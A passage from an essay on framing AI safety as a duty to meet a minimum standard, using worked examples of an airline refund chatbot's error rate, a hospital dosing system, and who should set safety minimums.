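A duty can instead set a minimum standard, which the organization then meets in the most cost-effective way. Suppose the airline decides that it owes passengers a chatbot that gets no more than one refund question in 200 wrong. It could meet that standard by hiring reviewers for $360,000 a year, by making the chatbot copy its answers from the policy page for $120,000, or by passing all 100,000 refund questions to staff at $4 each. The airline should choose the $120,000 option, without having to show a return. It can then weigh the remaining $480,000 of the original request against other projects on expected loss or any other financial ground.

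If the airline can't afford even $120,000, it can stop the chatbot from answering refund questions and link to the policy page instead. Lack of money is a strong objection to a duty to help everyone. It is a much weaker objection to a duty not to endanger people with your own product, because a company can usually fulfill that duty by not offering the product. Developers accept the same principle when they set conditions that a model must meet before release.

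Withholding a product can also hurt people. If the hospital's dosing system catches 100 dangerous errors a year and introduces two of its own, switching it off would leave patients worse off. The minimum must therefore account for what would happen without the system. The hospital would still owe the two patients something, such as a pharmacist's check on unusual doses and compensation if the check fails.

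Someone also has to set the minimum level of safety. HSE relies partly on good practice across an industry, which a single company can't rewrite, but many AI standards are still unfinished. An airline that sets its own minimum could accept one wrong answer in 50 because its chatbot already achieves that.
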